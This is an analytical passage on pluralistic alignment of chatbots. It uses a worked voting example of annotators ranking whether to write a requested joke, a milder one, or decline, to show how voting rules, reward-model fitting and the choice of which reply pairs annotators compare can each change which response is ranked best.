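Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that someone must decide which views count as reasonable, which perspectives are acceptable or which population to match. Presenting several views can also create false balance, and matching a population reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) relays the reply that ordinary training may already be compatible with presenting several views, since long answers usually include a few perspectives.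 *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains models to do this, with a method meant to work even for a single small model. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that covering many views isn't enough, because pluralism also concerns how a system handles conflict during a conversation.

Training a chatbot to present several acceptable answers requires different labels. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), when annotators pick only the best reply, a valid reply they didn't pick looks the same as an invalid one. Asking them whether each reply is acceptable would preserve some of the difference between the two.

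None of this helps a safety classifier, which must either block a reply or let it through. A written policy seems the best of the six options for that job, provided that its writers see how different groups feel about it and a panel reviews the hardest cases.

### Whether an acquisition function can be neutral

An acquisition function chooses which pairs of replies annotators compare, but not their answers. If all annotators shared one Bradley–Terry preference, this choice would be roughly neutral, because it would affect how quickly the reward model learned the scores but not which reply eventually scored highest.

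This is no longer true when people want different things. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options. Here, the options can stand for writing the joke as requested, writing a milder one, and declining.

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Write | Milder | Decline |
| 4 | Write | Decline | Milder |
| 9 | Milder | Decline | Write |
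| 4 | Decline | Write | Milder |
| 2 | Decline | Milder | Write |

Three respectable voting rules produce three different winners. The Borda count awards two points for a first choice and one for a second, and declining wins with 25 points against 24 and 20. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, and writing the joke wins 12–11. Comparing the options in pairs produces a cycle in which writing the joke beats the milder joke 12–11, the milder joke beats declining 13–10, and declining beats writing the joke 15–8. Ranked pairs resolves the cycle by dropping the narrowest result, so the milder joke wins.

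Developers already use such rules, usually without choosing them. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model trained on individual choices ranks replies by their Borda scores if it can give each reply any score and has unlimited data. In this example, it would rank declining first and writing last. If the developer first replaces the individual choices for each pair with the majority's choice, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts the pairs each reply wins. Each reply wins one, so all three tie.

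Now suppose the acquisition function selects only the two pairs that divide annotators most evenly, which are writing against the milder joke (12–11) and the milder joke against declining (13–10). The fitted reward model scores writing above the milder joke by ln(12/11), or 0.09, and the milder joke above declining by ln(13/10), or 0.26. Writing now ranks first and declining last, the reverse of the ranking from all three pairs. Of the 23 annotators, 15 still prefer declining to writing, but the developer never asked them about that pair.

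The result also depends on which replies are candidates. If the chatbot generates a second milder joke that annotators like exactly as much as the first, each gets 35.5 Borda points, counting a tie as half a win. Declining gets 35 and loses its lead. Conitzer and colleagues consider this sensitivity to near-copies, or "clones", a serious weakness for chatbots, which can easily produce many versions of one answer.

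Skipping a contested item isn't neutral, since the chatbot then relies on whatever its earlier training taught it. Weighting items or people, as WAPA does, openly favours some of them. Random selection doesn't steer towards particular disputes, but it allocates labels in proportion to how often topics appear in the pool, so a small religious group's concerns may receive almost none.

An acquisition function is closest to neutral when a legitimate body has already written the policy and annotators only apply it. Even then, it affects which gaps in the policy that body notices. The body won't see disputed items that the classifier is confident about unless the developer also reviews random samples and users' complaints. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what limits they place on a system, who sets them and whether those limits suppress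 some populations' views more than others'. Developers could do the same for an acquisition function by publishing which kinds of contested items it queried, who labelled them and which kinds it skipped.
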